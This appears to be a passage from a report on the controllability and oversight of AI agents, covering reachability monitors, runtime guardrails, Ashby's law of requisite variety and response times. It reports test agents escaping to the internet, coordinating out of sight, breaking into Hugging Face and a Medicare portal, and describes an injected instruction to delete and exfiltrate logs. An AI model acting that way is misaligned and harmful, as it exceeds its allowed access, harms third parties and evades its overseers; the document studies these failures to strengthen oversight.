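Researchers have applied these concepts to AI models since at least 2023. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defined a language model as controllable if every meaningful sentence has a starting prompt that makes the model almost certain to produce it within a finite number of steps. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) points out that the proof of controllability needed idealised assumptions, and that a model might reach some states only with negligible probability. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) limited the prompt's length and looked for outputs that were still reachable, which is closer to testing what a limited control can do.

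In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measured how well users can control a model by prompting it. In one experiment, they asked three small models for a story with a given formality, scored from 0 to 1. After each attempt, they told the model its story's score and the score they wanted. They then estimated which scores the models could reach from at least 90% of opening conversations.

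Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Even with feedback, the models often overshot the target. Larger models did better, but the largest in a separate comparison, with 14 billion parameters, still missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

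Their method gives a statistical guarantee without requiring any knowledge of how the model works. If every output counts as either safe or unsafe, their formula requires 368 random trials for 95% confidence that the trials include every outcome that occurs at least 1% of the time. But the guarantee does not cover rarer outcomes, and an attacker does not choose prompts at random. Cheng and colleagues also say that the guarantee does not transfer to different inputs, starting conversations or ways of scoring the output. Their set-up does not include an opponent, so it provides little evidence about whether an overseer could win the game.

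The type of intervention matters too. Developers can steer a model by changing its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that this almost always puts the model in an internal state that no prompt could produce, so testing what prompts can do doesn't show what steering can do. *When control meets large language models* (2026) reports that steering methods generally lack formal guarantees. One exception it describes, LiSeCo, has a guarantee that covers only attributes developers have defined in advance.

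### Safe sets for text and for agents

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, estimated which internal states of a language model lead to offensive text. The more cautious of their two monitors gave warning 7 to 10 tokens (words or parts of words) ahead on average. On Llama2-7b it caught 98% of unsafe responses but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. When they used it to steer five models, 54% to 85% of the responses that would have been unsafe became safe, depending on the model.

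The result is weaker than the word "reachability" suggests. Karnik and Bansal calculated what the model would do if left alone to choose the most likely next token every time. A flagged state is therefore one that leads to harm unless someone intervenes, whereas the game is meant to identify states that lead to harm even if someone does. They also used the same classifier of offensive language to train the monitor and to judge the results, and they did not test the monitor against attackers who adapt.

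*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) includes a means of recovery. Its guardrail estimates whether a safe course of action will remain after an agent's next move and, if not, substitutes a safer move. In one test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under $50 before checkout but could remove at most five items. An agent that used its removals on cheap items ran out before the total was low enough. The guardrail model succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o.

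In simulated driving, the guardrail model reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a version that had perfect information about the road. Another monitor, trained to recognise only whether the next action would cause a crash, helped little even with a capable recovery policy, because its warnings often came too late for recovery.

Pandya and colleagues found that their guardrail overestimated its ability to recover. It correctly classified only 56% of the actions it could not recover from. This kind of error is dangerous for an authority margin because it makes the safe set look larger than it is. The method also assumes a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action, and many environments where AI agents operate have no such simulator.

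Some proposals use a margin but do not measure authority. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) suggests allowing an action only if an agent's observed capacity exceeds the estimated unobserved risk by a set amount. "Capacity" here means evidence that the agent will act correctly, which can be strong even when overseers have no power to correct the agent. The paper calls its rule a design principle rather than a theorem and leaves quantitative testing to later work.

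The closest match to the game is a filter described by Baheri and Wei (2026) in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. The filter sits between an agent and its tools and uses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has confirmation to write to a protected directory, to decide which actions to allow. Baheri and Wei call the language model the controller, but in the game's terms it is the disturbance. They assume the model will always pick the allowed action most likely to end in irreversible harm, then calculate the probability of that harm within a fixed number of steps. The guarantee therefore holds for any model behind the filter, including a replacement.

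The effects of each action are estimated from logs of ordinary use, and actions the logs do not cover are treated as maximally uncertain. A simpler filter gave unseen hazards a probability of zero and so certified that there was no risk, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time.

Baheri and Wei tested a scripted agent and six set-ups of small Qwen2.5 models in a simulated file system. About a quarter of the episodes contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the worst set-up caused harm in 85% of its episodes. None of the 1,050 episodes run with the filter ended in harm. The largest model completed its task as often as it had without the filter, because the filter blocked only the deletions that the attacker had asked for.

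These results depend on strong assumptions. Stopping must always be possible and safe, the environment must not adapt to the agent, and someone must list every possible outcome of each action. The chosen facts must also capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei can test this last assumption using logs, and the test detected the omission when they removed the fact about confirmation. But they say the test can only refute a set of facts, not certify one.

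They also calculate how much a small violation could raise the bound on harm. If history can shift the probabilities of what happens next by a total of η, the bound over T steps may rise by up to Tη/2. With η = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points over the ten actions in their file-system test, and 100 points over 100 actions, at which point the bound no longer guarantees anything.

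## Whether overseers need as many responses as the system has behaviours

Overseers need the right kinds of response as well as enough capacity. A team that can repair 5,000 records a minute may still have no way to stop an agent from emailing customer data to strangers. Some writers on AI governance use the law of requisite variety, a theorem from the 1950s, to argue that people working without automated help can never have enough kinds of response to oversee AI agents.

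The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on how machines and living things regulate themselves. He used "variety" to mean the number of distinct items in a set, such as disturbances, responses or outcomes.

### Ashby's law and its proof

Ashby describes a game between a disturbance and a regulator, which in AI oversight is the overseer. The disturbance picks a row of a table, and the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The letter where they meet is the outcome. This table, a variation on one of his, has nine disturbances and three responses:

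| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | g | e |
| 2 | d | a | h |
| 3 | e | h | a |
| 4 | b | i | d |
| 5 | f | b | i |
| 6 | g | d | b |
| 7 | c | e | g |
| 8 | h | c | f |
| 9 | i | f | c |

No letter appears twice in the same column, so with three columns a letter can be the outcome of at most three disturbances. Nine disturbances therefore lead to at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below r/c. To get the same outcome for all nine disturbances, it needs at least nine responses.

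Here the regulator can reach that minimum by getting outcome a for disturbances 1 to 3, b for 4 to 6 and c for 7 to 9. But in Ashby's own table, which is the same size, even the best strategy leaves five outcomes, so having enough responses makes good control possible but does not guarantee it.

The proof of Ashby's law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Ashby notes that the law does not depend on experiment, because it concerns which tables of disturbances, responses and outcomes are possible. No invention can violate it, but it applies to an AI system only if the proof's assumption is true of that system.

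### The information overseers need

With variety measured as a logarithm, the law becomes a subtraction:

outcome variety ≥ disturbance variety − response variety

In bits, nine disturbances have a variety of 3.17 and three responses 1.58. The difference is about 1.58 bits, which again means three outcomes.

A more general version uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is on average. If D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, then

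H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

Here H(R|D) is how unpredictable the response is to someone who knows the disturbance. It is zero if overseers always respond to the same disturbance in the same way. If they pick responses at random, it equals H(R), so the two terms cancel and having a wider range of responses doesn't help.

However, entropy is a poor measure of danger. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) defines variety as entropy. By that measure, a fault that occurs one time in a thousand contributes about 0.01 bits, whether it is a spelling mistake or the loss of a database. A system that fails in the same way every day has an outcome entropy of zero. Overseers therefore also need to specify which outcomes are unacceptable.

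Overseers have to find out what has gone wrong before they can choose a response. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that neither better decisions nor more control authority will help if this information arrives too slowly.

For unstable systems, control theorists worked out the minimum rate of information around 2000, in a result called the data-rate theorem. Suppose an overseer knows only that some quantity lies within a certain range, and the range doubles at every step. One bit per step, saying whether the quantity is in the upper or lower half, cancels the doubling. If a system has several independent parts that grow by factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on at each step, the overseer needs

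bits per step > log₂|λ₁| + log₂|λ₂| + …

where the sum includes only the parts that grow.

In the earlier example, corrupted records doubled about every seven minutes, so the minimum is only one bit every seven minutes. But if each of the company's 3,000 agents had its own independent problem of this kind, the total would be about 430 bits a minute. Each of the six overseers would then have to make more than one perfectly informative yes-or-no decision every second.

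The theorem sets no limit on how strongly the overseer can correct the system, so an overseer needs enough authority as well as enough information. It also assumes a code with no wasted bits, which real alerts never achieve.

Where the information comes from also matters. Ashby's example is a thermostat in a water bath, which can't respond to a cold flask until the water has started to cool. A regulator that detects disturbances only through their effects can never be perfect, because the better it works, the less information it gets about them. Overseers who only hear about faults from customer complaints have the same problem.

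### The argument that human oversight must fail

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the law to companies that run large numbers of AI agents. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially as a company adds agents and tools and gives the agents more autonomy.
2. Human cognitive variety is fixed.
3. A regulator needs as much variety as the disturbances it has to counter.
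4. Unaided human oversight therefore fails "mathematically, not managerially".

They do not conclude that oversight is hopeless. They propose amplifying human variety with tools such as automated triage, summaries and AI-assisted supervision, until

human variety × gain ≥ agent variety

The gain is the amount of amplification, and the inequality has to hold at the agents' peak variety, not their average. Telukunta and colleagues would block the deployment of agents whenever the inequality does not hold. They also warn that a company that automates deployment well will add agents faster and so outgrow its oversight sooner.

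The three quantities in this inequality have no agreed unit, and the gain the overseers need depends enormously on which unit is used. If each of 3,000 agents can behave in ten ways, the agents have 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of behaviour. Overseers with 100 different responses would then need a gain of 10²⁹⁹⁸. Measured in bits, however, the agents' variety is about 9,966 and the overseers' about 6.6, so a gain of 1,500 is enough. Overseers can't work out from either figure how many people or monitors to add.

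Telukunta and colleagues also give an entropy version, in which O is the oversight system and A is the agents' behaviour:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

This inequality is always true, even for overseers who ignore the agents completely, so it cannot detect a shortage of oversight. The right-hand side measures how much information O and A share, which can never exceed the information in O.

These problems rule out using either inequality as a test, but the argument could still be right that people lack the variety they need.

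### Does the variety of behaviour keep growing?

Larger groups of agents have more ways to interact. A fleet of 3,000 agents contains about 4.5 million pairs, and doubling the fleet roughly quadruples that number. Some behaviour also appears only in groups. Telukunta and colleagues cite experiments in which populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents developed shared conventions and biases that no single agent had.

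But counting possible combinations overstates the variety overseers face. Ashby argued that in large systems generally, the parts of a disturbance often depend on each other. The real variety is then much lower than the first estimate, and a task that looked impossible may be manageable.

In a scenario from Telukunta and colleagues, an agent in an IT department mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and writes its conclusion to a shared store. Other agents read it and start locking accounts and isolating devices, and the human team receives thousands of plausible tickets. All the tickets stem from one fault. If the team recognises it, they can correct the shared record and tell the agents to stop locking accounts. If they treat every ticket as a separate problem, they will be overwhelmed.

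So the first premise holds for the number of possible behaviours but is much less reliable for the number of faults that need separate treatment. But an attacker can deliberately create new combinations, and past faults may provide little information about those.

### Is human variety fixed?

One person's attention is limited, but a company can hire specialists, train its staff and write rules in advance. Ashby lists increasing capacity as one remedy for a regulator that has too little. Telukunta and colleagues accept this, since their conclusion is only about unaided oversight.

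Automated help can also hide distinctions that overseers need. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent is limited by the range of actions it can take or the range of situations it can tell apart, whichever is smaller. The same applies to overseers. A dashboard that shows only red or green can support only two different responses, however many actions are available to the team. If a summary describes a data leak and a billing error in the same words, the team can't tell which response is needed.

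Amplification also changes who does the overseeing. Ashby claimed that a dictator's power to regulate a country is "just 1 man-power", even if it looks total. In a heavily automated oversight system, software would likewise do most of the regulating, and people would mainly oversee the software. Because that software can have faults of its own, Telukunta and colleagues want companies to measure how well the oversight system itself performs.

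### Does every behaviour need its own response?

The third premise is the weakest. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) states it in its usual form, that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever it controls. In Gershenson's example, a factory robot that fits four types of screw must tell four situations apart and act differently in each. If the factory adds two more types, the robot needs six responses.

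Ashby's assumption holds for screws, because each type needs its own treatment, but it fails for a stop command, which can cover a great many behaviours. Whether an agent is paying the wrong supplier or deleting records, a stop that works leads to the same outcome, in which the agent is no longer running.

Ashby allowed for responses that give the same outcome against several disturbances. With r disturbances and c responses, if each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls from r/c to r/(k × c). For a stop command that gives the same outcome against all nine disturbances, k is 9 and c is 1, so the minimum is one.

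He also gives an exercise about a butler who does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only two drinks to satisfy whoever arrives, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B.

Some defences don't need a different response to each attack. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who has to read and parry each attack, with a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of blow to the same slight disturbance. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article on the Principia Cybernetica website, gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, which is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment.

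The number of responses that overseers need is therefore the size of the smallest set that includes an acceptable response to every fault in the operating envelope. In this invented table for the company with 3,000 agents, "yes" means that the response prevents further harm from the fault:

| Fault | Remove payment permission | Block outgoing messages | Block edits and restore records | Stop the agents |
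|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate refunds | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Payments to the wrong supplier | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Unauthorised discount offers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Customer data sent to strangers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overwritten records | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the company can tolerate stopping the agents, one response covers all five faults. Otherwise it needs three, and the overseers have to know which of three groups a fault belongs to. To use a stop command, they only have to know that something is seriously wrong, which makes stopping especially useful against faults that nobody has anticipated.

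Defenders of the premise can reply that stopping is too coarse where the service has to continue. Ashby discusses a railway signalman handling several trains at once. The signalman could prevent every collision by stopping them all, but Ashby notes that acceptable outcomes will probably have to meet other conditions too. Each new condition can increase the number of responses needed. Suppose the company also has to keep paying legitimate refunds while it fixes the duplicates. It can then no longer remove the payment permission, so it needs a fourth response, such as a filter that blocks only repeated refunds.

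This reply saves part of the argument. Human overseers will run out of responses if the service must continue, faults need many different treatments and nobody has prepared those treatments. But if a system's owners can safely stop it, the variety of its behaviour does not by itself show that human oversight must fail.

### Responses that exist but have no effect

A list of available responses can overstate what overseers will do. Chin and colleagues call what a control system can do its intrinsic variety, and what it will do its effective variety. For example, a heating system may be powerful enough to keep a room warm in a blizzard, but if someone has set it never to run at full power, the room will get cold because the system's effective variety is lower than its intrinsic variety.

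They argue that Ashby's law applies to effective variety, and his proof supports them. The proof counts the outcomes of a strategy that assigns one response to each disturbance, so a response the strategy never uses has no effect. If overseers facing the nine disturbances never use the third response, they are left with at least five outcomes, even though its button is on their screen. Workload, unclear information or pressure from managers might keep them from using it.

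An overseer's variety also depends on how often it checks the system. A powerful heating system cannot keep a room at a steady temperature if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year. Similarly, Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a one-time audit cannot be the only oversight of AI agents that continuously choose new courses of action. Janssen calls this an application of Ashby's law rather than a proof, which is more careful than claiming mathematical proof that human oversight fails.

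Chin and colleagues also include reach, because a response may not extend to where the disturbance is. The company's six overseers may be able to pause every agent in their own fleet, but not a supplier's software that is already acting on an agent's order. More ways to pause their own agents would not stop that software.

### Giving the system less to do

A company can also reduce the variety that its overseers have to counter. An agent with 20 tools can make a sequence of five tool calls, with repeats allowed, in 3.2 million ways. With five tools, the number falls to 3,125. The count is a poor measure of danger, however, because permission to run any program may allow more harm than a hundred narrow permissions combined.

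Telukunta and colleagues, who say they have run such controls at a very large company, recommend giving each agent only the access it needs and checking that access at every call. They would enforce spending and time limits in the software between the agent and its tools rather than in the agent's instructions. An agent can misread or ignore an instruction, but it can't make a payment that the payment system blocks.

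Narrow permissions interfere little with an agent's useful work when it rarely has a good reason for the forbidden action, as with the deletions that Baheri and Wei's filter blocked. They interfere more when the same action is sometimes harmful and sometimes essential. An agent that repairs software may need to delete files, and without that permission it will either leave the work unfinished or keep asking a person to delete them.

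Spending limits create work because someone has to review legitimate payments above them. In an earlier example, 200 agents could each make 20 payments an hour of up to $500. If they make all 4,000 payments in an hour and another 80 legitimate ones are above the limit, reviewing those 80 at three minutes each takes four people's entire time. A higher limit would free them for other work but increase the possible loss.

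Rate limits have to allow for busy periods. If a product recall produces ten times the usual number of refunds, a limit that lets them all through also lets a faulty agent pay out ten times as much. The company can raise the limit temporarily, but then someone has to decide whether a surge is genuine.

If harm spreads by itself, slowing the agents down can greatly reduce the authority that overseers need. In the example of corrupted records, a team that started after 20 minutes had to repair nearly 1,500 records a minute. If limits on copying halved the rate of spread, the team would have to repair only about 410 a minute. But the limits would also slow the agents' sharing of correct information.

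Isolation works in a similar way. If the company divides its 3,000 agents into 30 separate groups of 100, the number of pairs of agents that can interact falls by 97%, from about 4.5 million to 148,500. An error that spreads between agents can then reach at most 100 of them. But a refund agent may be unable to see what a delivery agent in another group has learned about the same customer, so the company has to repeat work or build controlled links between groups.

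Isolation does not help if the same faulty update reaches every group. Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different underlying models for critical work, so that the agents are less likely to fail together. This also makes oversight harder, because the team has to understand more kinds of systems and faults.

A company can also release agents in stages, starting with a small number and adding more if they behave well. Telukunta and colleagues suggest tying this to an error budget:

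error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions

If the target is 99.9% correct decisions, agents that make 100,000 decisions have an error budget of 100. The company would give them more autonomy while plenty of the budget remains and less as it runs out. But a simple count treats a misspelled name and a deleted database as one error each, so the most serious errors need separate limits.

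Staged release delays the benefits of the agents not yet released, and a small trial can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 decisions and 30 agents make 3,000 decisions between them during the trial, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 26%. The full fleet of 3,000 agents would make 300,000 decisions in the same time and encounter the fault about 30 times. The trial also includes only 435 pairs of agents, so it provides little evidence about faults that arise when thousands of agents interact.

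## Whether intervention arrives in time

A team can have the right responses and enough capacity, and still use them too late. An intervention prevents irreversible harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time to irreversible harm

The time available to intervene and the time the response takes are both counted from when the harmful behaviour starts. Suppose an agent begins paying the wrong suppliers at 10:00 and the bank can recall the payments until 10:30. If the first alert comes at 10:20, the team has only ten of the 30 minutes left to decide and act.

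The time available to intervene depends on the action. A company might have weeks to recover a mistaken refund from a regular customer, but it can't recall an email once a stranger has read it.

### Process safety time

Designers of chemical plants and refineries work with the same inequality. In IEC 61511, an industrial safety standard, process safety time is roughly the time between a failure and the accident it would cause if the safety system did nothing. Many designers give the safety system only half that time to respond, in case they have overestimated how long the accident would take to develop. This rule of thumb leaves a margin of 100% over the response time.

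In a made-up example, a reactor vessel would burst 60 seconds after its cooling failed. The designers allow half that time, 30 seconds, for three devices to respond. They might give the pressure sensor three seconds, the computer that decides whether to act one second, and the valve that relieves the pressure 20 seconds. A faster computer would hardly help, because the valve takes most of the time. In human oversight of AI, the decision is more often the slowest part.

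The three devices take 24 seconds in total. If the pressure first needs 25 seconds to reach the level at which the sensor reacts, the valve finishes opening 49 seconds after the failure, which is before the vessel bursts but 19 seconds past the 30-second limit. The designers could make the sensor react at a lower pressure and accept more false alarms, buy a faster valve, or use a bigger vessel so that the pressure rises more slowly. Similarly, an AI company could use more sensitive monitors, quicker ways to pause agents, or slower agents.

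If people are too slow to respond in time, designers leave them out of the immediate response. German nuclear rules, for example, require automatic protection systems to handle the first 30 minutes of an accident without help from the operators.

### How long people take

Researchers have measured human response times most thoroughly for self-driving cars that ask the driver to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers on a simulated motorway at 70 miles an hour, asking them to resume control when there was no emergency. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds when watching the road and 6.1 seconds when reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds.

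Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds to take back control on average across experiments, but individual averages ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone. Response times also varied more in conditions with slower averages, so anything that delays the typical driver probably delays the slowest ones even more.

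People can respond quickly but badly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned 32 drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before the car reached its limits. Drivers given five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse than those given seven. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. A time budget that ends when someone touches the wheel or clicks "pause" leaves out part of the response.

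Computer security teams take far longer. In the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, attackers went undetected for a median of 11 days (*M-Trends 2025*). The median was 10 days when the victims noticed the intrusion themselves and 26 when another organisation told them. These cases were serious enough for a company to hire investigators, so they don't represent all intrusions. CrowdStrike, another security company, estimated that criminal intruders in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to move from the first computer they broke into to another, and 51 seconds in the fastest case.

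A driver who looks up can see the road and has few options, mainly steering or braking, whereas security staff have to work out what happened before they know what to stop. Overseers of AI agents will usually be closer to the security staff's position, so the takeover studies are better evidence of how much response times vary than of how many seconds an AI overseer needs.

### Why the slow tail matters more than the mean

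Suppose a team has ten minutes to respond to a fault. Its median response takes five minutes, but some take much longer, so the average is 8.2. If the times follow a lognormal distribution (which has a long tail of slow responses) with this median and average, the team is late about 24% of the time, and the slowest 1% of its responses take more than about 51 minutes. Another team has a slightly longer average but always takes between eight and nine minutes, so it is never late.

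A team with a 1% chance of responding late to each fault has a 63% chance of being late at least once in 100 independent faults. If the harm spreads by itself, as corrupted records did in the earlier example, responding ten minutes late adds more harm than responding ten minutes early prevents.

The stages of an intervention are often slow at the same time. At night, fewer people are watching the alerts, the person who can authorise a shutdown is asleep, and the engineer who knows how to carry it out is at home. A company that measures each stage separately during working hours can therefore underestimate the longest time the whole intervention could take.

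### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its software. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, a technician had missed one of Knight's eight order-routing servers when installing new code. When the market opened at 9:30, that server ran old code that no longer recognised when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

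While Knight was processing 212 customer orders, a fault caused it to make more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. This left it with billions of dollars in positions it had not meant to take. It eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

The first signs had come about an hour and a half before the harm started. From around 8:00, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. If someone had understood the first ones, the time left to fix the server would have been longer than the whole crisis.

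Once trading began, Knight's technology staff tried to find the cause while the system was still sending orders. The firm had no procedures for such an incident. In one attempted repair, the staff misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then behaved like the faulty one, which made the disturbance larger.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions but had not linked it to any automatic control. The unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, reaching about $6.65 billion. An enforced limit would have taken effect almost at once. Without it, the firm depended on people to diagnose the fault while the positions kept growing.

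### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and looking for ways to pass it. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's incident report and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's reconstruction.

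| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders find a serious compromise and take the affected service offline | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet | |
| 11 July | | Agents run their first commands on production systems |
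| 13 July | | Security team cuts network access; the last recorded action is at 14:14 UTC |
| 16 July | | Company announces the intrusion without knowing who caused it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises a new alert | |
| 20 July | Staff link their agents to the attack, tell Hugging Face and start containment | Staff confirm that stolen credentials match |
| 23–29 July | Staff shut down the models in stages | |

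OpenAI's containment started 12 days after the agents reached the internet, and a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The company ran the tests itself and could have stopped them at any time. On 27 June, its responders traced the suspicious activity to the right test. A hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, which may have made the alert easier to dismiss. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

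An earlier signal came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and other agents reach the internet without permission. But the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not recognise how significant the agents' communication was in early July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first saw even the July attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as a result of how the models pursued hard tasks.

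The agents organised themselves much faster than that. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined their messages in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The first message appeared on the main board on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over 1,000 messages. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 were taking part in the attack. Someone who reviewed the board once a day would have had two or three chances to notice by then.

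OpenAI says the agents inside Hugging Face went from running code in one place to having administrative control over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. If both figures are right, the response took nearly four times as long as the escalation, not counting any time needed to detect the attack.

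Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, but noze reports that the company failed to connect them and raise their priority while the attack was under way. The agents took 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July alone, or about one every 11 seconds. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions in the whole attack failed. The failures hid the successful steps and made detection harder, according to Hugging Face's engineers in extracts collected by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

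11 July was also a Saturday. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It used AI to analyse the logs in hours rather than the usual days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it switched to one it could run itself. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready, which would shorten the decision stage in the next emergency.

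The fact that the attack ended is only weak evidence that anyone intervened well. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but many of the agents' test runs had already ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. The attack might have been much harder to stop if all 700 agents had still been running.

After OpenAI identified its agents, it needed more than one action to stop them. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used to communicate. OpenAI reported that all workloads for that family of models were shut down by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. An organisation that measures response time only up to its first "stop" command would leave out the nine days between 20 and 29 July.

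A later episode may show the same gap between noticing and acting. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes an allegation that an agent escaped its isolated environment during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, OpenAI had made detection much faster since July but had not connected it to an automatic stop.

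### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

One of OpenAI's agents also accessed a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government released documents about it on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened:

- On 19 June, Australian time, the agent accessed the portal.
- By 12 August, OpenAI had an internal record of it.
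- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- On 11 September, someone at the agency saw the email, and on 14 September the agency validated the report.
- The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out about the access, and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The second delay was deliberate. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the access without the email.

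The delay mattered because OpenAI could stop its own agent, but only the agency could secure the portal. When one organisation can detect a problem but only another can fix it, the response time should include both the time taken to send a warning and the time the warning goes unread.

Finding such incidents afterwards is also slow. The week before the hearing, OpenAI announced that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search for others, using AI models to help review about 50 petabytes of data. It had so far informed more than 100 organisations. The search can help them limit the damage and may prevent later incidents, but it comes too late to stop what the agents have already done.

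### Is real-time override worth relying on?

These cases support people who doubt that human override can be the main safeguard. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes this argument about military AI in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He says the highest-stakes decisions, which people usually think humans should approve or veto, are often those with the least time and information, so a last-minute override is "structurally fragile".

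Santoro's example is a white van in a combat zone, where intelligence has linked a threat to a van of that description. Someone has to judge from the van's movements and surroundings whether it is dangerous. Santoro argues that if the clues are systematic enough to guide a person, designers can in principle build them into the system. If they aren't, the decision depends on the intuition of someone who may be tired and frightened. He responds similarly to the objection that combat is too unpredictable for a model, arguing that an unfamiliar situation is hard for a stressed operator too.

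Santoro proposes that commanders and designers decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, and step in if it was, instead of second-guessing individual decisions.

The white-van argument assumes that the operator has no information the system lacks. But a soldier may have just heard on the radio that the van belongs to a hospital, and a veto could then save lives even if it would be useless in most cases. The argument also shows only that the designers' rules will be consistent, not that they will be good.

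People watching for systemic failures also have limited time to stop them. Knight's fault was systemic, and its staff knew something was badly wrong, but they took about 45 minutes to stop it. Safeguards built into a system's design can fail too. OpenAI had designed its test environment to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out anyway, and someone then had to notice and intervene.

Alternatively, a company can keep people in charge but give them more time, by holding an action before it takes effect, carrying it out in stages or making it reversible. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, partly support this approach. They would give AI agents wider powers only where there is evidence of, among other things, failure detection, safe recovery and suitable human control, and they warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective.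 They do not measure how much time any of these arrangements gives people. They also note that researchers often test recovery only in environments that can be reset, which provides little evidence about recovery in the real world.

A hold is easiest to justify when nobody needs the action immediately. If a supplier's invoice is due in 30 days, holding the payment for an hour does almost no harm and gives the company time to catch a mistake. The same delay does much more harm to a customer waiting for a wrongly blocked card to be unblocked.

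Staged commitment limits the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it. The company could pay ten of 1,000 invoices, check the results, pay another 100 and then pay the rest. A fault that affects every invoice would appear in the first ten, but a rare one might not, as in a small trial release of agents. Checking also takes time, and people may not recognise a fault when they see it.

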